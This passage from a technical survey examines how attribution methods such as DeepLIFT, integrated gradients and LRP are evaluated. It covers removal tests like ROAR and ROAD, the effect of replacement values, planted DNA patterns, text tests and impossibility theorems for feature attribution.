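Across 1,000 test images, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel changed the log-odds more than the other methods that pass scores backward through the network. Guided backpropagation did poorly. Shrikumar and colleagues think this may be because it discards negative values and so can't separate the classes well. They got similar results when they computed integrated gradients with 5 and with 10 steps, so a coarse approximation of the integral probably doesn't explain why integrated gradients did worse than DeepLIFT. To illustrate the test, they chose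 an image on which gradient times input or integrated gradients had done especially well.

This is good evidence for RevealCancel on this task. Erasing a pixel turns it black, the normal background of a digit, so an 8 with part of its left side missing still looks like something the network has seen. But black was also the baseline for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, so the test replaced pixels with the same value these methods compare them against. Photographs have no equally natural replacement value.

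### Checking amounts as well as order

Ancona and colleagues ran a removal test on another digit network, deleting one pixel at a time. They compared integrated gradients with occlusion, which scores each pixel by setting it alone to zero. Deleting the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 deletions, removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients had changed it more. They concluded that occlusion is better at describing single features and integrated gradients at describing the joint effect of many.

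To study this systematically, they defined a property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution has it if, for every set S of n features,

sum of the scores in S = F(x) − F(x with the features in S set to zero)

If n is the total number of features, sensitivity-n is the same as summation-to-delta with a zero baseline. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-n for n = 1 by construction. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied, including DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, satisfies it for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

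The four-feature model shows why. Deleting x₁ alone lowers the output by 6, and so does deleting x₂ alone, so each feature would need a score of 6. But deleting both also lowers the output by 6, so the two scores would have to add up to 6, which is impossible if each is 6.

Since perfect agreement is impossible, Ancona and colleagues measured the correlation between the two sides of the equation. For each input and each n they drew 100 random sets of features, and they averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs per data set. In the four-feature model there are few enough sets to use all of them:

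| Features deleted together | Correlation, Rescale | Correlation, RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 3 | −0.23 | −0.64 |

RevealCancel does better when the test removes one or two features and worse when it removes three, so a single correlation means little without the number of features removed.

Ancona and colleagues concluded from this test that DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients, because the two methods' correlations were very close except on the LSTM. Both methods were preferable to occlusion for large sets of pixels, but occlusion was better at finding the few most important ones. On a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods had nearly perfect correlations at almost every n, because the network treated each word almost independently. On Inception V3, a large ImageNet classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor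 at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. This is a serious weakness for anyone who reads red pixels as evidence for a class and blue ones as evidence against it. The comparison did not include RevealCancel.

Correlation ignores scale, so scores that are all ten times too large can still get a perfect result. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure without this gap in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*. If I is a random change to the input and mᵢ is the multiplier of feature i, the infidelity is the average over many draws of I of

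(I₁m₁ + I₂m₂ + … + Iₙmₙ − [F(x) − F(x − I)])²

The sum is the drop in output that the explanation predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. Lower values are better. If the perturbation I sets some features to zero and the baseline is also zero, each Iᵢmᵢ for a deleted feature is its DeepLIFT score.

Suppose the perturbation I deletes one of the example's four features at random. Rescale's only error is for x₂, where it predicts a drop of 0 and the actual drop is 6, so its infidelity is 36/4 = 9. RevealCancel predicts 3 instead of 6 for both x₁ and x₂, so its infidelity is (9 + 9)/4 = 4.5. RevealCancel scores better because infidelity squares the errors, which makes two errors of 3 count less than one error of 6. Its infidelity is also half of Rescale's when I deletes two or three features, although Rescale had the better correlation at three.

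The choice of distribution for the perturbation I affects the result as much as the choice of n affects Sensitivity-n. If I is always tiny, the gradient gives the best possible multipliers, and DeepLIFT will score worse than the gradient wherever the network is saturated. That wouldn't show a flaw in DeepLIFT, because its scores are meant to describe the whole step from the baseline to the input.

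### Images unlike anything in the training data

All these tests run the model on inputs with features missing. A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond to it unpredictably. When the output falls, we don't know whether the network lost information it had been using or was disrupted by the grey patches. *Back to the Baseline* credits this objection to Hooker and colleagues (2019). It matters for comparisons between methods because their maps remove pixels in different patterns. A map with scattered high scores removes scattered dots, while a smooth map removes a block.

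Hooker and colleagues responded with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The experimenter replaces the highest-scored share of pixels with grey in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with grey patches, a large drop in accuracy means the deleted pixels must have contained information that the rest of the image lacks.

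Retraining takes a lot of computation, since every attribution method and every share of deleted pixels needs its own training run. It also means that ROAR tests a new model instead of the one being explained. Suppose a table has two identical columns and the original model uses only the first. DeepLIFT correctly gives that column all the credit. When that column is deleted, the new model learns to use the second one and is just as accurate, so ROAR rates a faithful explanation as worthless. ROAR can also favor an explanation that wrongly credits a column the original model ignored, because deleting that column can make the new model less accurate if it would have used it.

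The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If an attribution map highlights exactly the strokes of a digit, painting those strokes grey leaves a grey digit, which a retrained network can learn to recognize. This gets easier the more closely the map traces the digit.

A later test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses the original network without retraining it. To make the deletions harder to detect, it replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The altered image looks much more natural than one with grey holes.

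But the neighbours may restore what the test was supposed to remove. Take a row of pixels with a bright stripe in it:

0, 0, 9, 9, 9, 0, 0

Deleting only the middle 9 changes almost nothing, because the average of its neighbours is 9, but deleting all three makes the stripe disappear. ROAD therefore tends to favour maps with compact regions of high scores over maps with scattered ones, even if the scattered pixels matter just as much to the network. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients often produce scattered scores on photographs.

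*Back to the Baseline* raises a related objection to filling the deleted regions with a generative image model. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, the test deletes it, and the image model uses the rest of the picture to generate new snow. The classifier's output stays high, so the map appears wrong. This kind of replacement is safe only if the classifier doesn't rely on the background, but whether it does is one of the things an explanation is supposed to show.

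### When the replacement value picks the winner

*Back to the Baseline* also measured how much the replacement value affects the outcome. It tested more than 15 attribution methods and 11 replacement values on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The replacement values included zero, the data set's mean or median colour, a random colour, two kinds of noise, the image's own average colour, shuffled pixels, and two ways of scrambling the image's frequencies.

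In deletion tests, the ranking of the methods depended strongly on the value used to replace the removed features. This was also true for a vision transformer. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look better by choosing a replacement value that suits it.

The ranking on the ResNet50 was much more stable under insertion, but this was because the test relies mostly on images unlike the training data, where the network's behaviour is least meaningful. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and a method scores well if it quickly turns that image back into something the network recognises. The experiments measured how far the network's internal values for each altered image were from those for the nearest training image. By this measure, on average 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while about 80% of the deletion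 score came from images that were still fairly close.

Symmetric relevance gain, the insertion score minus the deletion score, looked more stable in earlier work that used fewer replacement values. With 10 replacement values and 12 attribution methods, its ranking of the methods was also unstable.

The effect appears even in a linear model. Take y = 3a + b with a = 2 and b = 5, so the output is 11:

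| Replacement | Change in output from replacing a | Change in output from replacing b |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −6 | −5 |
| One | −3 | −4 |
| Add noise between 0 and 1 | +1.5 on average | +0.5 on average |

The best ranking puts a first when the replacement value is zero and b first when it is one. Reversing the signs in the first two rows gives DeepLIFT's scores for baselines of zero and one. So in a linear model, DeepLIFT gets the best possible deletion score whenever the test's replacement value equals DeepLIFT's baseline, but another method can score better when they differ. A good score therefore depends as much on matching these two settings as on the method.

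*Back to the Baseline* proves the result for replacement with zero, where gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give the best order. It also claims that the plain gradient is best when the test adds noise between 0 and 1, but this is backwards. Such noise is positive on average, so it raises the output most where the weight is largest, and the gradient's order gives the worst deletion score. In the example, the gradient ranks a first, and adding noise to a raises the output by 1.5. The broader point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights under added noise, but also on the feature values when features are set to zero.

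A good replacement value should remove information while keeping the image close to the network's training data. None of the 11 did both, and those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. For several of them, a version of ResNet50 assigned an image made up only of replacement values to a class with high confidence, even though such an image contains nothing to classify.

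The proposed remedy is to compute a separate replacement image for each network. An optimiser searches for an image that makes every input to the network's last layer zero, so that only that layer's constants determine the output. To keep the image fairly natural, the search fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the data set's average and changes only how the frequencies line up. The resulting images differ greatly between networks. They balanced removing information with staying close to the training data better than the fixed replacement values did.

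This is an improvement, but it doesn't settle which ranking of the methods is right. The search may not find the best image, as *Back to the Baseline* acknowledges. An image that looks empty when whole may also stop looking empty when the test pastes pieces of it into a photograph, because pasting creates new edges. And a better balance on these two criteria doesn't prove that the method with the best score is the most faithful.

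### Recent results for DeepLIFT's relatives

In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) used ROAD to compare integrated gradients with several methods that score groups of pixels. They chose ROAD because deletion and insertion create artificial images and ROAR requires retraining. Their own method, also called H-Sets, looks for pixels whose effects on the output depend on each other and scores them as a group. The table shows how much accuracy the networks lost on 1,000 correctly classified images when ROAD replaced the highest-scored pixels. A larger loss is better. CUB is a collection of bird photographs.

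| Network | Integrated gradients, ImageNet | H-Sets, ImageNet | Integrated gradients, CUB | H-Sets, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

H-Sets ranked first of the six methods in all eight cases. Integrated gradients ranked second on CUB with three of the four networks, but last on ImageNet with MobileNetV3. Even with the replacement procedure fixed, a method's rank on one network is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

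ROAD gives better scores to compact regions, which probably helped H-Sets, since it uses an image segmentation program to keep its groups of pixels together. H-Sets also owes part of its success to integrated gradients, the method it outscores, because it starts each group from the pixel that integrated gradients scores highest within a segment. When Mehrotra and colleagues started from random pixels instead, the score fell from 0.26 to 0.17 for ResNet101 on ImageNet and from 0.65 to 0.50 for VGG16 on CUB. The score of 0.50 is lower than integrated gradients achieved alone.

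Kakati and Puhan tested MambaLIFT, their extension of DeepLIFT to the VMamba vision models. They replaced pixels with the data set's mean colour in steps of 10%, first from the highest-scored pixel down and then from the lowest-scored up. They subtracted the area under the first curve from the area under the second. The second curve is an insertion curve when read backwards, because it then shows the highest-scored pixels being restored first. The measure therefore combines deletion and insertion, the same kind of combination that proved unstable in *Back to the Baseline*. VMamba-T is the smaller of the two models in the table, and the scores are averages over 1,000 photographs that were not used to tune the methods.

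| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, mean-colour baseline | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| LRP, adapted to the models' normalisation layers | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Integrated gradients, noise baselines | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLRP is a version of LRP for this family of models. Gradient times input did no better than random scores on the larger model. Integrated gradients with the mean-colour baseline scored surprisingly low, given that the test also replaced pixels with the mean colour. Matching the baseline to the replacement value therefore isn't guaranteed to help in a deep network, although it is in a linear model.

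Kakati and Puhan then repeated the test, replacing pixels with blurred ones. MambaLIFT stayed well ahead of integrated gradients with the same noise baselines, but its lead over MambaLRP disappeared. On VMamba-T, MambaLIFT met only their criterion for being at most 0.10 worse than MambaLRP. On VMamba-B, the two methods were equivalent within that margin. Kakati and Puhan had chosen both methods' settings using mean-colour replacement on a separate set of 1,000 photographs. This was fair to both, but it means that the mean-colour results come from the same kind of test used to tune the methods.

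These figures are not scores for DeepLIFT itself. In its convolutional layers, MambaLIFT uses a rule borrowed from LRP that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the unit's overall change. A setting called γ controls how much. With γ = 0, these layers follow DeepLIFT's Linear rule, so this version is the closest to DeepLIFT. On the photographs used for tuning, the scores for VMamba-T were:

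| Method | Mean-colour baseline | Noise baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 2.52 |
| MambaLIFT, γ = 0 | 2.05 | 2.79 |
| MambaLIFT, γ = 0.15 | 3.75 | 4.10 |

With noise baselines, the version closest to DeepLIFT is only slightly better than integrated gradients, and the borrowed rule accounts for about five sixths of MambaLIFT's lead. With a mean-colour baseline, DeepLIFT's rules help a great deal on their own. The results are encouraging for DeepLIFT's approach on these models, but they don't show that DeepLIFT is generally more faithful than integrated gradients.

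The test also ranks pixels by the absolute size of their scores, which can penalise a correct explanation. Suppose an explanation correctly scores the three features of a linear model as 5, −4 and 1, so the output is 2. Deleting the features by absolute size gives outputs of −3, 1 and 0, because deleting the −4 pushes the output back up. Deleting the same features from the most positive score to the most negative gives −3, −4 and 0, and a much smaller area under the output curve.

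### Removing parts of the network

MambaLIFT also scores internal parts of the network, so Kakati and Puhan checked those scores by removal too. They reset one part at a time to its values on the baseline image, left everything else as it was, and recorded how much the logit fell. They did this for parts in every block of VMamba-T and compared each fall with the part's MambaLIFT score.

The agreement was weak. For the path that carries image content into the model's memory, the rank correlation between credit and effect was between 0.29 and 0.39, depending on the baseline. For the memory itself it was between −0.11 and −0.03, so the credit said almost nothing about the effect. Cutting the memory in all blocks at once, on 250 photographs, gave these results as percentages of the output difference:

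| Baseline | Credit given to the memory | Effect of cutting it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 30% | Logit rose by 29% |
| Mean colour | 10% | Logit rose by 25% |
| Strong blur | 56% | Logit fell by 15% |

With two of the three baselines, MambaLIFT's scores say that the memory raised the output, but the output went up without it.

Credit and effect disagree because the steps are large and the parts interact, not because of a programming error. When Kakati and Puhan set γ to 0 and moved the baseline very close to the input, the two agreed to within 0.14%. In the four-feature model, RevealCancel gives x₂ a score of 3, but deleting x₂ lowers the output by 6, because the deletion removes the whole joint effect and the score includes only half of it. Resetting one part while the others keep their values also puts the network into a state that no real image produces, so the objection about unfamiliar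 inputs applies inside the network too.

Kakati and Puhan say that their scores account for the output difference but don't estimate the effect of an intervention. An engineer who wants to know whether the model depends on its memory should remove it and measure the result, because the scores can be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

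## Tests with a known right answer

Removal tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows the correct scores for a trained network. One way around this is to build a data set in which only certain features, chosen in advance, determine the label. A researcher then trains a network on it and checks whether the attributions pick out those features. DNA suits this test because artificial sequences are easy to make. For real sequences, the underlying truth is usually unknown, according to *inMOTIFin*, a paper on simulation software.

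The weakness of these tests is that the researcher knows what determines the label, but not what the network uses. Suppose a planted pattern has eight letters and the network learns to recognise it from the first five. A faithful attribution would give the other three letters a score of zero, and this would be counted as an error. The review *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code* also warns that attributions can vary between models that predict about equally well, and that the scores of patterns that tend to occur together may be redistributed. So when a method misses a planted feature, either the method or the researcher's assumption about the network may be wrong.

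### Planted patterns in DNA

The simulation in which DeepLIFT sometimes missed TAL1 was a test of this kind. Shrikumar and colleagues inserted up to three copies of a pattern at random positions in the 200-letter sequences. A quarter of the sequences contained both GATA1 and TAL1, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. The network had two convolutional layers, a step that averaged over positions, and one dense layer. It learned to detect GATA1, TAL1, and both together as three separate tasks.

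Half of the sequences with TAL1 also contain GATA1, as do half of those without TAL1, so the network can't use one pattern to predict whether the other is present.

For each test sequence, the team found the five best matches to each pattern and added up the scores of the letters in each match. They expected the following for TAL1, and the same for GATA1 with the roles swapped:

- TAL1 matches score high on the TAL1 task.
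- They score low on the GATA1 task.
- Stronger matches score higher than weak ones.
- TAL1 matches score high on the task of detecting both patterns.
- On that task, they score higher if the sequence also contains GATA1.

In sequences containing both patterns, a strong TAL1 match counted as missed if its total score on the joint task was zero or negative.

| Method | Strong TAL1 matches missed | Other findings |
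|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Some | Hardly separated good matches from excellent ones |
| Guided backpropagation times input | None | Credited TAL1 on the GATA1 task, and scored matches no higher when both patterns were present |
| Integrated gradients | Some | Scores rose gradually with match strength |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale on all layers | Some | Scores rose gradually |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel on all layers | None | Noisier scores |
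| DeepLIFT, Rescale on convolutional layers, RevealCancel on the dense layer | None | Less noise |

The misses resemble the failure on the min network. If the dense layer computes the minimum of the two patterns' evidence, then for a sequence with one copy of GATA1 and three of TAL1, the Rescale rule gives GATA1 a score of 1 and TAL1 a score of 0. RevealCancel gives each 0.5. Removing any one copy of TAL1 would leave the minimum at 1, so a score of 0 is defensible for each copy alone. But removing all three would lower the minimum to 0, so the score is misleading for the three together.

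If the three copies share the 0.5 equally, each gets only 0.17. Shrikumar and colleagues saw something similar in their RevealCancel scores, which fell into tiers depending on how many copies of a pattern the sequence contained. A low score for one copy doesn't mean the pattern has little effect on the network's output.

On the convolutional layers, Rescale has the advantage of ignoring detectors whose output stays at 0. For example, the GATA detector from the comparison of DNA baselines outputs max(0, count − 3). With the letter frequencies as the baseline, the baseline count is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1. If the sequence has GATC at this position, the count is 3 and the output is 0, the same as at the baseline, so Rescale gives every letter a score of 0.

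RevealCancel also measures what the three matching letters would do without the mismatch, which is to raise the count from 1.1 to 3.3 and the output to 0.3. Averaging this 0.3 with their effect when the mismatch is present, which is 0, gives the three letters 0.15 between them, and the last position gets −0.15. RevealCancel therefore assigns credit even though the unit never fired. A network applies its detectors all along the sequence, so it produces many such near misses. Shrikumar and colleagues think this is why the mixed version was less noisy.

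Even here the right answer isn't completely known. The letters CAGATG, which belong to the TAL1 pattern, appear by chance in about 4% of random 200-letter sequences with these letter frequencies. The researcher labels such a sequence as having no TAL1, but a network may well respond to the chance copy. If it does, the attribution should highlight that copy.

### Interactions and laboratory measurements

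*Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* used DeepLIFT scores to look for patterns that act together. Its 60,000 simulated sequences contained the ELF1 pattern, the SIX5 pattern or both, in equal numbers, and only those with both were labelled positive. Some sequences also contained AP1 or TAL1 as decoys that did not affect the label. The network classified every held-out sequence correctly, and according to the paper, this suggests it had learned the interaction.

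Perfect accuracy doesn't establish this. A network could compute its logit as

10 · (ELF1 present) + 10 · (SIX5 present) − 15

This gives a logit of −5 with one pattern and +5 with both, so every prediction is right, but each pattern adds 10 whether or not the other is present. A method that reported no interaction in the logit would be correct about this network but fail the test. The last expectation in the GATA1 and TAL1 test depends on the same assumption about what the network learned.

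In some simulations the arrangement matters too. *BaGGLS* describes a test that plants the REST pattern, two parts in a fixed order and at a fixed spacing, in sequences of 500 letters. Scores for single letters can mark both parts, but they can't show that the order matters. BaGGLS therefore fits a statistical model of interactions to attribution scores from many sequences. Its evaluation used 45 data sets of 2,000 sequences each.

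Comparing attribution scores with laboratory measurements avoids artificial data, but it tests the network and the attribution method together. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* used data from reporter assays, which measure how strongly each of many DNA fragments switches on a gene. It compared DeepLIFT's scores with those of Sharpr, a method that calculates a score for each DNA letter from the same measurements.

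The comparison covered about 328,000 places in the DNA that match a known binding pattern. At least one method gave 51,730 of these a significantly higher average score than shuffled control patterns. Both methods did so for 10,556 of those 51,730, or 20.4%, about four times as many as expected by chance. Across all the matches, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43, so one set accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other.

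This is evidence that DeepLIFT finds some real regulatory patterns, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both methods start from the same data. The disagreements are also hard to interpret, because the network may have learned the biology badly, DeepLIFT may have explained the network badly, or Sharpr may be wrong.

### Two tests on text

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) found right answers in ordinary text without planting anything or asking people to mark the important words.

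The first test used hybrid documents, made by shuffling the sentences of many documents and joining them in groups of ten. The source documents were either newsgroup posts on 20 topics or positive and negative Yelp reviews. A network classified each hybrid document, and an attribution method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest came from a document of the predicted class. For example, if the network classified a hybrid post as electronics, the top word had to come from an electronics post.

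The other test relied on grammar. A network read an English sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. In "the dogs near the old fence", the subject "dogs" determines the answer, although "fence" is closer to the verb. When the network predicted correctly, an attribution method got a hit if it gave the subject the highest score.

The table shows the published hit rates averaged over five networks for each kind of hybrid document and four for the grammar test. LIMSSE is Poerner and colleagues' version of LIME for text.

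| Method | Hybrid reviews | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| LRP | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Random word | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Last word before the verb | | | 0.67 |

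DeepLIFT and LRP were the most consistent methods. LIMSSE did best on hybrid documents, but it learns from snippets of at most six words, so it can't detect longer dependencies. On the grammar test, it did slightly worse than always picking the last word. Picking a word by the size of its gradient was no better than picking one at random on reviews, where random choices do well because there are only two classes.

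The DeepLIFT in this table used a form of the Rescale rule with an all-zero baseline. It treated gates, the units in recurrent networks that multiply other units' values, as fixed weights that receive no credit, which avoids the problem with products that Ancona and colleagues found. In Ancona and colleagues' removal test on an LSTM, DeepLIFT and LRP did worse than gradient times input, and Poerner and colleagues note that the two studies handled gates differently. The good results may therefore not carry over to software that passes credit through the gates.

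When the network predicted the wrong grammatical number, a method scored a hit if its top word was a noun with the number the network had predicted. DeepLIFT's hit rate was only 52% to 63%, compared with about 12% for random words. Part of the drop may come from the test, because a faithful explanation can miss the target. In "few if any events in history", for example, "few" is a good clue to a plural verb but isn't a noun. Positive reviews can likewise contain negative sentences. Poerner and colleagues advise against taking the hit rates at face value but consider the comparison between methods valid. That is reasonable for large gaps, such as those on the grammar test, but less so for differences of one or two points.

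They also give an example of why human judgement is a poor substitute for a known answer. The surname Kolstad appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in electronics posts. LRP marked it as evidence for electronics, but the human annotator did not. The name was a useful clue to the topic in this collection, so LRP was probably right that the network used it.

Both tests use only the highest-scored word. They show that DeepLIFT usually finds an important word, but not whether it scores the other words correctly.

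Comparisons with a trivial method like the last-word rule matter for images too. Suppose a researcher adds a small coloured patch to some training photographs and gives those photographs the same label, so that the network learns to rely on the patch. An attribution map should highlight the patch. But an edge detector would also highlight a patch with sharp borders, so a method's success is evidence about the network only if it outperforms the edge detector. Tests with known object parts have a different problem. If a network can identify a bird's species from its wing, a map that leaves out the beak may be correct even though the beak also differs between species.

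### What the scores cannot reveal about nearby inputs

Some questions have a right answer that can be found by running the trained model. For example, to find out whether a higher income would help a loan applicant, one can raise the income, run the model again and compare the outputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that a large class of attribution methods can't reliably answer such questions.

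Three networks with a single input x show the problem. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score of x | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2x − 2 · max(0, x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3x − 4 · max(0, x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Summation-to-delta makes the score 1 in all three cases, since x is the only feature. Yet raising x slightly increases the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The gradients at x = 1 are 1, 0 and −1, so they distinguish the three cases. Networks with the same outputs around an input can also get different scores. The network 0.5 + max(0, x − 0.5) equals x for every input above 0.5, but its output at the baseline is 0.5, so its score at x = 1 is 0.5 instead of 1.

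The theorem extends this to models with many features. It has four conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that it satisfies summation-to-delta, with the baseline outputs averaged if there are several.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.
- At least some of the baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
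- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Now take any two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling, and any rule for deciding between them from the scores. Let specificity be the probability that the rule recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity the probability that it recognises the second, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

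specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The proof constructs one model of each kind with identical scores, as in the table, so no rule based on the scores can tell them apart.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead people about trained networks. For an average case, Bilodeau and colleagues use models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and baseline values whose nth powers average between 0.5 and 1. They conclude that the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. Their proof omits a term, the average of the baseline values, and the one-quarter figure can be wrong when that average is positive. With n = 2, the signs differ about 2% of the time for a single baseline of 0.8 and about 31% of the time for a single baseline of −0.8.

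### Whether the theorem covers DeepLIFT

Bilodeau and colleagues name integrated gradients and SHAP as methods that meet the conditions. DeepLIFT is complete but not always linear. Subtracting one of the two equivalent networks from the other gave a function that is zero everywhere. This function is the sum of two separate zero functions, so linearity requires both scores to be 0, but the Rescale rule gave −1.97 and 1.97.

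DeepLIFT is therefore outside the theorem as stated, but the same limit applies to it, with either rule. The proof uses models that are sums of one-feature functions, and one can build such a model as a network with a separate branch for each feature. Summation-to-delta then forces DeepLIFT to give each feature a score equal to the change in its own branch's output, which is what linearity requires. Two such networks can have the same DeepLIFT scores and opposite behaviour near the input.

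The theorem limits what a user can learn from the scores of complete and linear methods. Sarpong and Commey misstate it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. In fact, integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity under mild conditions, and all complete and linear methods agree on the models in the proof.

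### How the scores do on real data

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. To get the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output and whether the output was especially sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. They did not test DeepLIFT.

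The test of direction was harsher than necessary. On the tabular data, one of the baselines for integrated gradients was each feature's average. In a linear model with weight w, the score is then w · (x − average), which changes sign when x is below the average, although raising x has the same effect everywhere. The decision rule compared the score with a fixed threshold, so it would do little better than guessing even on a linear model. The sign change may partly explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since x − minimum is never negative. Dividing the score by the difference from the baseline, which gives DeepLIFT's multiplier, recovers w and the right answer in the linear model. This doesn't fix the method in general, because the multiplier is 1 in every row of the three-network table.

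The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to run the model on many nearby inputs. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature, and the user wants to know whether changing the feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε. With n randomly chosen test values, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and the procedure never reports an effect that isn't there. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs of the model give a 92% chance. If the output can change 100 times as fast, a 90% chance takes about 575 runs. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that the user varies together, and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs even with L = 1.
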